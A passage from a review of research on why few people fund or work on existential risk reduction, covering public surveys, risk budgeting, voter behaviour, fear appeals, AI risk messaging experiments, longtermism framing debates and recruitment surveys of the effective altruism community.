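People often give extinction prevention a very high priority when researchers ask about it directly. In Schubert and colleagues' preliminary survey, 183 Americans rated whether funding it was more important than funding other areas of government. Their average was 5.4 on a 7-point scale where 4 meant equally important. In Coleman and colleagues' first American sample, 63% agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant in that sample wanted to spend 11% of global income on it, about as much as the world spends on health care.

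Coleman and colleagues got a different result when they asked their second American sample to rank eight issues by importance. Extinction prevention came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

One reason for the difference is that a person can agree with one statement that extinction is the highest priority and with another that cancer is, but in a ranking they have to put one below the other. Some people in the first sample contradicted themselves. If 63% said that extinction should be the top priority and 71% set a threshold above their own estimate, at least 34% did both. These people probably used "highest priority" to mean "very important".

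The absence of alternatives cannot be the whole explanation, because Schubert and colleagues' question did mention education, health care and social security. But it grouped them as areas of government, in a survey mainly about extinction. The ranking listed particular problems, such as homelessness, that participants may have seen on their way to work.

The lower position may also be closer to what people believe on reflection. Many think that relieving present suffering comes before protecting people who do not yet exist, and a low rank given for that reason would be a reasoned judgement rather than a barrier. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine this possibility rigorously.

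Participants also disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about where to rank any other issue, which suggests that many put it near the top while others put it near the bottom. Existential risk organisations could fill their posts from a small fraction of the people who ranked it first, so something besides the average person's view must help explain why so few people work at them.

### Dividing money among several disasters

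People who fund existential risk reduction must choose among risks, and the usual ways of comparing options can mislead them. A hospital that loses one patient can still save the next, but if one catastrophe ends humanity, surviving the others doesn't help. Humanity must survive every risk, so if the risks are independent, its chance of surviving them all is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

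Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, illustrate the consequences with two catastrophes. Humanity has a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project would help more, because it more than doubles one of the two chances being multiplied, while the second exactly doubles the other. The first would raise the overall chance to 9% × 40% = 3.6%, compared with 4% × 80% = 3.2% for the second. The second project nevertheless looks much better, since it adds 40 percentage points instead of 5.

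Elga and colleagues derived a general rule for dividing a budget among risks. They define a risk's "complacency" as the current chance of surviving it divided by the amount that spending the whole budget on it would add to that chance. Low complacency means that the risk is severe, cheap to reduce, or both. Each risk worth funding should get an equal share of the budget, plus the amount by which its complacency falls below the average of the funded risks, or minus the amount by which it exceeds that average.

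Suppose the two projects above each cost the whole budget, and that half the money would buy half the improvement. The complacencies are 4/5 = 0.8 and 40/40 = 1.0, with an average of 0.9. The first risk should get 60% of the budget (50% plus 10%) and the second 40%. Humanity's chance of surviving both becomes 7% × 56% = 3.92%. An even split would give 3.90%, so in this case the simplest method is almost as good as the best one.

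In the experiment, 783 Americans played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three disasters. They correctly gave more to risks that money could reduce more easily, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers then described the projects by how much they raised the chance of survival. In another version, they also stated the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which left participants with little arithmetic to do. Neither change improved the decisions. An attention check was failed by 59% of the people who saw the multipliers, compared with about a third of the others.

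This mistake probably matters little in practice. Most of the disasters in the experiment had probabilities far higher than any real estimate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the paper's illustrated example uses disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave humanity less than a 0.1% chance of survival. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the risks are small. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth only 10% more than the same increase in the second. Donors would lose much more by misjudging which projects work. The experiment assumed that participants wanted to reduce existential risk, so it cannot explain why other people give nothing.

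### Victims nobody can identify

Charities often show donors one child instead of a statistic because they believe people give more to someone they can identify. In *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested a very weak form of this idea. Laboratory participants were more willing to compensate people who had already lost money than people who were about to lose it, though they knew nothing about either group. In a field study, people gave more to a charity when it had already chosen a family to help from a list than when it would choose one from the same list later.

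If this finding applies to extinction, prevention is at a serious disadvantage, because there are no victims yet and, if prevention succeeds, nobody will know that it saved them. Explaining the problem to donors may not help. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people that donors tend to favour identified victims over statistical ones. Those people then gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones, so the lesson reduced giving overall.

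Later studies have cast doubt on the underlying effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman tried to replicate this work and failed, though they used hypothetical donations. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, their margin of error allows identification to explain at most 0.3% of the variation between people. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different experiment, from 2005, which had found that people gave more to a single identified victim. With 2,003 American participants, they found no difference between an identified victim and an unidentified one.

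Neither team tested Small and Loewenstein's narrower comparison between a victim already chosen and one chosen later, so that result may still hold. But the lack of identifiable victims is now a weak explanation for the shortage of money, and campaigners have little reason to expect a photograph to end that shortage.

### A certain rescue or a better gamble

Donors to existential risk work usually pay for a small change in a probability, and many people prefer help that is certain. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, but 72% of the students chose the certain rescue.

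When the researchers described the same options to other students as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Later experiments have confirmed the reversal, though with a smaller effect. People's dislike of uncertain help therefore depends on how they see the outcome. They prefer certainty when they are thinking of lives they could save, but will take risks to avoid a loss they expect. A donor who sees extinction as a loss already on its way might accept long odds that they would refuse from an ordinary charity.

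People also care about how likely success is to begin with. In experiments published in 2020, Joshua Lewis and Joseph Simmons found that people would pay more to raise a chance of success from 80% to 90% than from 10% to 20%. They argue that people want to look back on a decision that was followed by success, even if the success would have come anyway. A project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe is unlikely to give them that. But humanity's survival this century is already likely on most estimates, so a donor put off by such a project might still be happy to help raise the chance of survival from 94% to 95%.

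Some experiments use real money and an "extinction" that affects only the player. Players in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* earned a bonus over 100 rounds. Each round carried a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of extinction, which wiped out the bonus and stopped them from earning any more. Players could pay a small sum to halve that chance, and pay again to halve it again. They spent too much on reducing the small risks and too little on the larger ones, so they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

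*Decision making under extinction risk*, which reports three experiments with a similar gambling task, found that people chose broadly sensible strategies but chased their losses and paid too little attention to the size of the stakes. Players in both games knew the exact odds and kept the whole benefit of being careful. They had nobody else to rely on, so free-riding cannot explain their mistakes.

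These games tested how people protect their own money, and most of the studies of extinction itself asked only for opinions. None of the experiments described here gave participants money that they could either keep or donate to an existential risk charity, so they cannot show how much of the stated concern would remain if participants were asked to give. Elections are a closer test, since votes have consequences and voters pay taxes.

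### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with government disaster spending in each county. This spending was either relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, or preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so that a county's usual politics or exposure to storms would not distort the results.

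When the government raised disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although it was far better value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage on average across past projects, but noted that the next project in line would probably achieve less. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

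The title describes voters as short-sighted, but the results suggest a more specific explanation. Voters did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term either, so the lack of reward was not simply due to a later president getting the credit. When Healy and Malhotra separated the types of relief, they found that voters rewarded payments to individuals but not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. Voters seem to have responded to money they received themselves. Preventing extinction benefits everyone without paying anyone directly, so politicians should expect little reward from voters for it, even if the work is urgent and quick.

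Election results cannot show whether voters dislike preparedness or just don't notice it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 Americans about their priorities in a 2021 survey. Of these, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. About 30% mentioned prevention in their own words before the researchers brought it up, nearly as many as mentioned relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The preference for prevention was still strong in a second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent.

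Participants also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much additional support as spending more on relief. The few real votes on prevention are consistent with this. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster prevention proposals that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all proposals that legislatures put to voters. Some of the 11 votes followed recent disasters, which may have increased support.

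The results of the two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Relief follows disasters that have been widely covered in the news, while a strengthened flood wall gets attention mainly when it fails. The participants who judged the imaginary governors knew exactly what each had done, but real voters seldom have that information. Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically assume that voters care more about relief, and fund it in the hope of winning re-election.

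Gilens and colleagues found that personal exposure to disasters did not predict support for prevention, which is evidence against the idea that people need a disaster to make them care. People who have lived through a flood may have learned how useful relief is, as well as how useful a flood wall would have been.

The economic account of free-riding predicts more support for taxes than for donations, which fits the surveys fairly well. But voters are familiar with floods and know roughly what a flood wall does. A government that spent money on making AI systems safer or on detecting new pathogens would first have to explain the danger and then persuade voters that the money had reduced it.

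## Experiments on frightening messages and on the words used for the cause

Explaining the danger of extinction to voters or possible recruits may frighten them. Psychologists have tested hundreds of fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by stressing a threat. Most of these were about health, and far fewer experiments concern AI or extinction. People who work on existential risk have also argued for years about how to describe their cause, especially whether to mention future generations.

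### When fear leads to action

A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung might quit, or might look away and keep smoking. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, summarised in *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), to explain these different reactions. People first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then consider efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could manage it. Those who think they can act try to control the danger, while those who feel helpless try to control their fear by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

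The model predicts that the more convincing a warning about extinction is, the more it needs a credible remedy. Someone who comes to believe that AI will probably kill everyone, and that nobody can stop it, may stop reading about AI. The people Witte had in mind avoid thinking about the threat, whereas Growiec and Prettner's fatalists do nothing because they have worked out that prevention is a bad investment.

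The largest test, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), supports a milder version of this. It pooled experiments on 248 separate samples, with 27,372 people in total. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, instead of the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

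| Type of message | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| No statement about efficacy | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Stressed how severe the harm is | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
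| Stressed that it could happen to the reader | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stressed both | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |

Messages with no statement about efficacy were about half as effective as those with one, but they did not backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no other circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In 21 samples from studies that tested both moderately and very frightening messages, the very frightening ones were neither more nor less effective.

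Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, got a result closer to Witte's prediction. They included only the six experiments they found that varied both threat and efficacy and measured actual behaviour. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and the effect was then 0.31 standard deviations.

Six studies are not many, but the two analyses could differ for good reasons. The larger one mixed behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. It also compared messages with and without a statement about efficacy, and people can feel able to act without being told they can. Most smokers, for example, already know that quitting would help, whereas hardly anyone knows what they could do about an engineered pathogen. Warning people about one without offering a remedy is therefore more likely to leave them feeling helpless.

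### Whether the results apply to careers and donations

About four fifths of the samples concerned health. Only 13 concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was similar, at 0.24, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.45. More than half of the samples were of university students, for whom the average effect was 0.34, compared with 0.14 for the general population. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, fear appeals may work better on students choosing a career than on older people with money to give.

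A single donation is a one-time action, like getting vaccinated. A career in biosecurity is more like taking up exercise, because the person has to keep it up for years, and it demands far more of them than the behaviors health campaigns usually promote. The effect of one frightening message on career choice is therefore probably smaller than any of the averages in the table.

The difference in efficacy is probably more important. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, whereas a donation to pandemic prevention barely changes the donor's own risk. Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey doubted that typical citizens could do much about extinction. A recruiter cannot honestly promise readers that acting will protect them, as a doctor offering a vaccine can, but could say that a few thousand specialists might lower the risk, and that someone with the reader's training could become one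 of them through a particular course or job.

Recruiters also need far fewer people than health campaigns do, and an average effect doesn't show whether the people who respond most strongly would be good at the work.

### Warnings about AI

Some critics object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Someone who believes this has a reason not to work on extinction risk, even if they think the risk is real.

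Hoes and Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in content. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

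The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The only sign that they distracted people from those harms came in the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. This difference was not quite statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment, which was larger, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

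However, people rated the two concerns on separate scales, so they did not have to choose between them, as a regulator with a small staff or a foundation with a fixed budget must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, had argued that resources have not moved away from current harms, but the experiments are not evidence for or against that claim.

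A few headlines expose people to a message only briefly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after.

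Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, rose from about 51% to 57%. The average rose most, by 12 percentage points, among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

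The audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study had no control group, and one of its two researchers gave the talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk put them off. The questions covered only the threat, not whether people felt able to do anything about it, so the results don't show whether the newcomers left more willing to help or more inclined to avoid the subject.

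*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging result for existential warnings. The study, by the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation, aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 American adults saw short messages about AI on six themes, with three messages per theme. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

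This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last. It cannot show whether the existential messages would have persuaded people who saw no others, or whether they put anyone off. The theme was also tested with only three messages, and different wording might have done better. One badly received message about a chatbot therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, although they also concerned deaths on a huge scale.

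Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations, including terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world. On this account, people dismiss a message like "everyone dies" because it frightens them. Research on fear appeals gives this explanation little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions and confirmed none of them, and messages that mentioned death still had positive effects on average, even weeks later. Messages that mentioned death and also asked people to give up something that raised their self-esteem may be an exception. Their average effect was slightly negative, but chance could explain it. An engineer who is proud of building AI systems might be in that position.

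They also suggest that people engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and this explanation fits the evidence better. Nearly everyone has a job or knows someone who might lose one. But the winning theme had a weakness. People in the focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They feel the threat but may not see anything they could do about it through politics.

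Mentioning extinction does not always make a cause less popular. For *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), Rethink Priorities showed about 1,400 American adults short descriptions of various causes. Some read that pandemic preparedness meant strengthening health systems to detect and respond to outbreaks. Others read that it meant reducing the risk of disastrous pandemics, including man-made ones, that could threaten "the destruction of humanity". Both groups liked the cause about equally. Liking a cause is much easier than acting on it, but this result makes it doubtful that people recoil from any mention of extinction.

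### Whether to mention future generations

A message about existential risk can stress how bad extinction would be, or how soon it might happen to the reader. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, messages that stressed only severity raised intentions to act but had no reliable effect on behaviour, while messages that stressed both severity and the reader's own risk changed behaviour. Longtermism is mostly an argument about severity, because it concerns how much humanity would lose. In 2022 two writers within effective altruism argued that introductions to the cause should put much more emphasis on the danger to people already alive.

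In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), Neel Nanda argued that the case for working on existential risk needs only two claims, that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that engineered or natural pathogens have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda worked full-time on AI safety but did not consider himself a longtermist, and he thought his disagreements with longtermists made almost no difference to what he should do. He argued that introductions to effective altruism lose people by adding controversial moral claims, such as that future people count equally, to claims about AI that are already strange.

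The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He saw no reason to begin by asking how much people in the year 30,000 matter if AI might kill "you and everyone you know" within a few decades. He added that the simpler message focuses disagreement on the right question, whether the danger is real.

Alexander acknowledged that the two views could recommend different things. Suppose we can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or gain a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death and we ignore future generations, both options are worth as much as saving 100 million lives. A longtermist would strongly prefer the chance to prevent the war. But Alexander thought such choices hardly ever come up. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing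 the apocalypse is worth 7,000 present lives, which the best global health charities could save for about $30 million. He thought spending that much on existential risk would probably lower it by much more than one in a million.

Claire Zabel, who made grants to build the field, also argued in *EA and longtermism: not a crux for saving the world* (2023) that recruiters who prioritise existential risk should talk more about that risk and transformative technology, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. The journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that reducing existential risk seems important even without big philosophical ideas.

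The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, disagreed in a reply to Alexander. He argued that the best introduction depends on the person and the setting, and that people who have thought about an idea for years are bad at guessing how it sounds to newcomers. Even small changes in wording matter, since "future generations" and "the unborn" can refer to the same people but bring different politics to mind. He therefore wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on, though he preferred longtermism because it was closer to his own views.

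MacAskill's reply also cited earlier message tests by Rethink Priorities. The three most popular messages said that the pandemic had shown the need to prepare for threats to humanity's long-term future, that people's children or grandchildren might well face such a threat, and that it was important to ensure a good future for generations beyond them. He took this as evidence that longtermism is at least as appealing as existential risk. But the first two messages were about risk, and none required readers to think about people thousands of years from now.

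MacAskill's strongest argument was that people's reasons for joining a cause affect what they do later. Animal advocates sometimes recommend eating less meat for health reasons, and some listeners then replace beef with chicken, which makes more animals suffer. Someone who joins AI safety only to protect people alive today might similarly decide that AI's potential to cure diseases and extend their life outweighs the danger, and that companies should build it faster. If progress in AI slowed down, they might leave rather than move to the next most serious threat to humanity.

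This argument shows that the choice of message can affect how many people join, which people join, and how long they stay. It does not show that longtermism is the better introduction, because a recruit can learn about future generations after joining. Schubert and colleagues' experiments with a reminder of long-term consequences did not follow participants into jobs, and neither did the tests MacAskill cited.

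The shorter case is also incomplete because it leaves out tractability. Nanda granted that newcomers should be sceptical, that people could reasonably think other problems are even bigger, and that some would accept the argument but be unable to motivate themselves to act on it.

### Prevention without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

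They consider a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which amounts to 181,500 lives across 330 million people.

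American government agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based partly on how much extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. The lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million per life saved, which makes the 181,500 lives worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today. The package therefore passes the test by a wide margin. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

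Most of these assumptions are cautious, and Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. But the 0.1-point figure is their judgement and isn't based on evidence about what each measure would achieve. With the other figures unchanged, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. For pandemics, they also give an argument that avoids guessing about unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year. They expect the pandemic measures to cost less than that and to lower the chance by at least that much.

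They also think longtermism would be a bad basis for public policy because it justifies too much, including policies voters would not accept. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions, health care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and might permanently isolate groups of people in shelters so that they could rebuild civilisation.

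The argument is less helpful to a private donor. If the package reduced the risk by 0.1 points, it would save 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. That is extremely cheap by the American government's standards, but by Alexander's figures the best global health charities save a life for about $4,300. Even if the package reduced the risk by 0.5 points, it would cost $16,000 per life. The best projects in the package could be much cheaper than these averages, but a donor who cares only about people alive today cannot assume that existential risk is the better choice. Counting future generations could reverse the comparison. Longtermism may therefore matter more to donors than to voters, although the debate has mostly treated it as a question of how to introduce the cause.

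### What the public thinks of the names

In the autumn of 2024, Rethink Priorities reported two tests of the names themselves. In the first, about 2,100 American adults saw either a list of terms, a list of descriptions without the terms, or both together. Longtermism did badly in all three groups. More participants chose it as their least favourite item than chose any other, and the fewest chose it as their favourite. People liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" nearly as much as "effective giving", one of the most popular terms, while "existential security" did relatively poorly.

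In the second test, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction received the highest ratings. Effective altruism, effective giving and climate change action were rated slightly lower, and longtermism far lower. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would pick effective giving, the second least popular item, over longtermism if they had to choose. Participants also most wanted to learn more about global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety.

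A new name would probably not make longtermism popular, since Americans disliked the description even without the word. But the comparison with existential risk reduction was slightly unfair, because that description listed familiar dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, while the one for longtermism said that influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" is a key moral priority. People could easily prefer a project with an obvious purpose to a statement of moral philosophy. A description of longtermism that mentioned grandchildren might have done better. The researchers warned against relying heavily on these early results.

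The low scores for some terms mostly reflected indifference, because many people gave neutral answers to unfamiliar names shown without an explanation. The British public also did not particularly dislike effective altruism, which they rated about as highly as action on climate change. This doesn't contradict Berger's remark that the name has baggage, because officials and journalists who have followed the movement's scandals and political fights may react to it quite differently from people who first see it in a survey.

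Rethink Priorities also invited people to bet on six of the results in advance. The bettors got four wrong, including all three comparisons in which effective giving or effective altruism lost to AI safety, pandemic preparedness or global catastrophic risk reduction. These errors support MacAskill's view that it is hard to guess how people will react to a name. The tests have not supported his hunch that longtermism might be the more appealing message, though the name the public likes may not be the one that attracts researchers or donors.

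### What machine learning researchers wanted to read

AI safety needs people with technical skills, and their tastes may differ from the public's. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns gave eight essays and talks to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from people who had published at three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was.

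They preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers. Their favourite was *More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt on how larger systems can behave in qualitatively new ways. The least popular was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI systems. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why such systems might be hard to control also did poorly. Effective altruists tended to admire both. In their comments, the researchers often objected to philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and said they wanted empirical evidence.

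The ranking has several weaknesses besides the small sample. Everyone received the texts in the same order, so earlier ones may have affected opinions of later ones. Gates also helped run the study, and a talk by Gates ranked second. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that some of the popular texts were less direct about existential risk. Researchers may have liked these texts because they could agree with them without changing their work. Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone's view of the risk changed or whether anyone later took up safety research.

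## Surveys and interviews on who enters the field and who stays out

Machine learning researchers may find an essay convincing and still not change jobs, so what persuades them only partly explains who works on existential risk. Several organisations have asked people in or near the field how they got there, and others have asked AI researchers in general what they think of the danger. Hardly anyone has surveyed people who considered the work and turned it down.

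### How people found the field

In late 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed about 200 people, most of whom were doing longtermist work or interested in it. It mainly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports what these people thought had most increased the good they could do. By one measure, they gave organisations about 40% of the credit, conversations and other contact with particular people 30%, written work 15%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms 10%. The most influential organisations included 80,000 Hours and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer had about as much influence as whole organisations.

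Groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40% to 55% of the credit that respondents gave to all effective altruism groups. Rose thought much more might be achieved at other leading universities, such as Princeton and MIT. A student elsewhere may never have heard the case for existential risk work, rather than having heard it and disagreed.

Rethink Priorities surveys the wider effective altruism movement, which also includes people who work on global poverty or animal welfare. Respondents to its *EA Survey 2020* most often said that personal contacts, 80,000 Hours, the charity evaluator GiveWell and local groups had influenced their ability to do good. Of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 survey, about 18% first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 16% from 80,000 Hours, and 13% from a book, article or blog post. The share who first heard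 of it through LessWrong fell from 39% in the 2014 survey to less than 10% in the 2024 survey.

Respondents in 2024 could also select multiple factors that had helped them get involved. About 59% chose 80,000 Hours, or 53% excluding people whom 80,000 Hours had referred to the survey. Personal contact came next at 45%, chosen by 61% of highly engaged members and 27% of less engaged ones. Friends may draw people further in, but committed members also make friends at conferences and local meetings. If friends do increase engagement, knowing nobody in the movement is a social barrier even for someone who has read the arguments.

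### Who feels at home

The 2024 respondents were 69% men and 26% women, 75% were white, and their average age was 32. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Politically, 70% leaned left and fewer than 5% leaned right. Open Philanthropy's invited sample was more academic. In that sample, 61% had studied at one of the top 15 universities, 68% had studied science, engineering or a similar subject, and 39% had or were working towards a doctorate.

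People who study AI's risks are also highly educated. Of the 93 AI safety and ethics researchers surveyed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), 44% had a PhD and 24% were working towards one. These figures could discourage people with less education from applying, even for the many jobs in the field that don't require research training.

Men made up 81% of the 4,260 AI researchers surveyed in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). A field that recruits heavily from technical subjects would probably have more men than women even if everyone felt equally welcome, so the shortage of women in existential risk work doesn't necessarily mean that the field puts them off.

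Women and men tend to find their way into effective altruism differently. Women were more likely than men to have first heard of it from someone they knew (25% against 15%). Men were about twice as likely to say that LessWrong or Scott Alexander's blog had helped them get involved. In the 2020 survey, men were also more satisfied with the community. Women make up a larger share of newer members than of long-standing ones, which could mean either that the movement now recruits more women or that women leave sooner. A single survey of current members cannot show which.

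Most people in these samples found the movement young. Open Philanthropy's respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them. In the 2024 survey, half of respondents had become involved by 24, though the average age at joining has risen from about 25 for the earliest members to about 28 for recent ones. Older people may join less often because they rarely encounter the ideas, or because they have more seniority and income to lose by changing careers. They may also like the community less, since older respondents in 2020 were less satisfied with it.

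### What AI researchers think of the danger

The best-known evidence on AI researchers' views is the 2023 survey led by Grace. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 70% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, according to DailyAI.

O'Donovan and colleagues got very different results by asking a different question. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, only 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Elsewhere in the survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

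O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. They also object to Grace's survey because it treated researchers as forecasters and came from an organisation that focuses on existential risk. The two results are compatible, though. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation because they think misinformation is almost certain to do harm.

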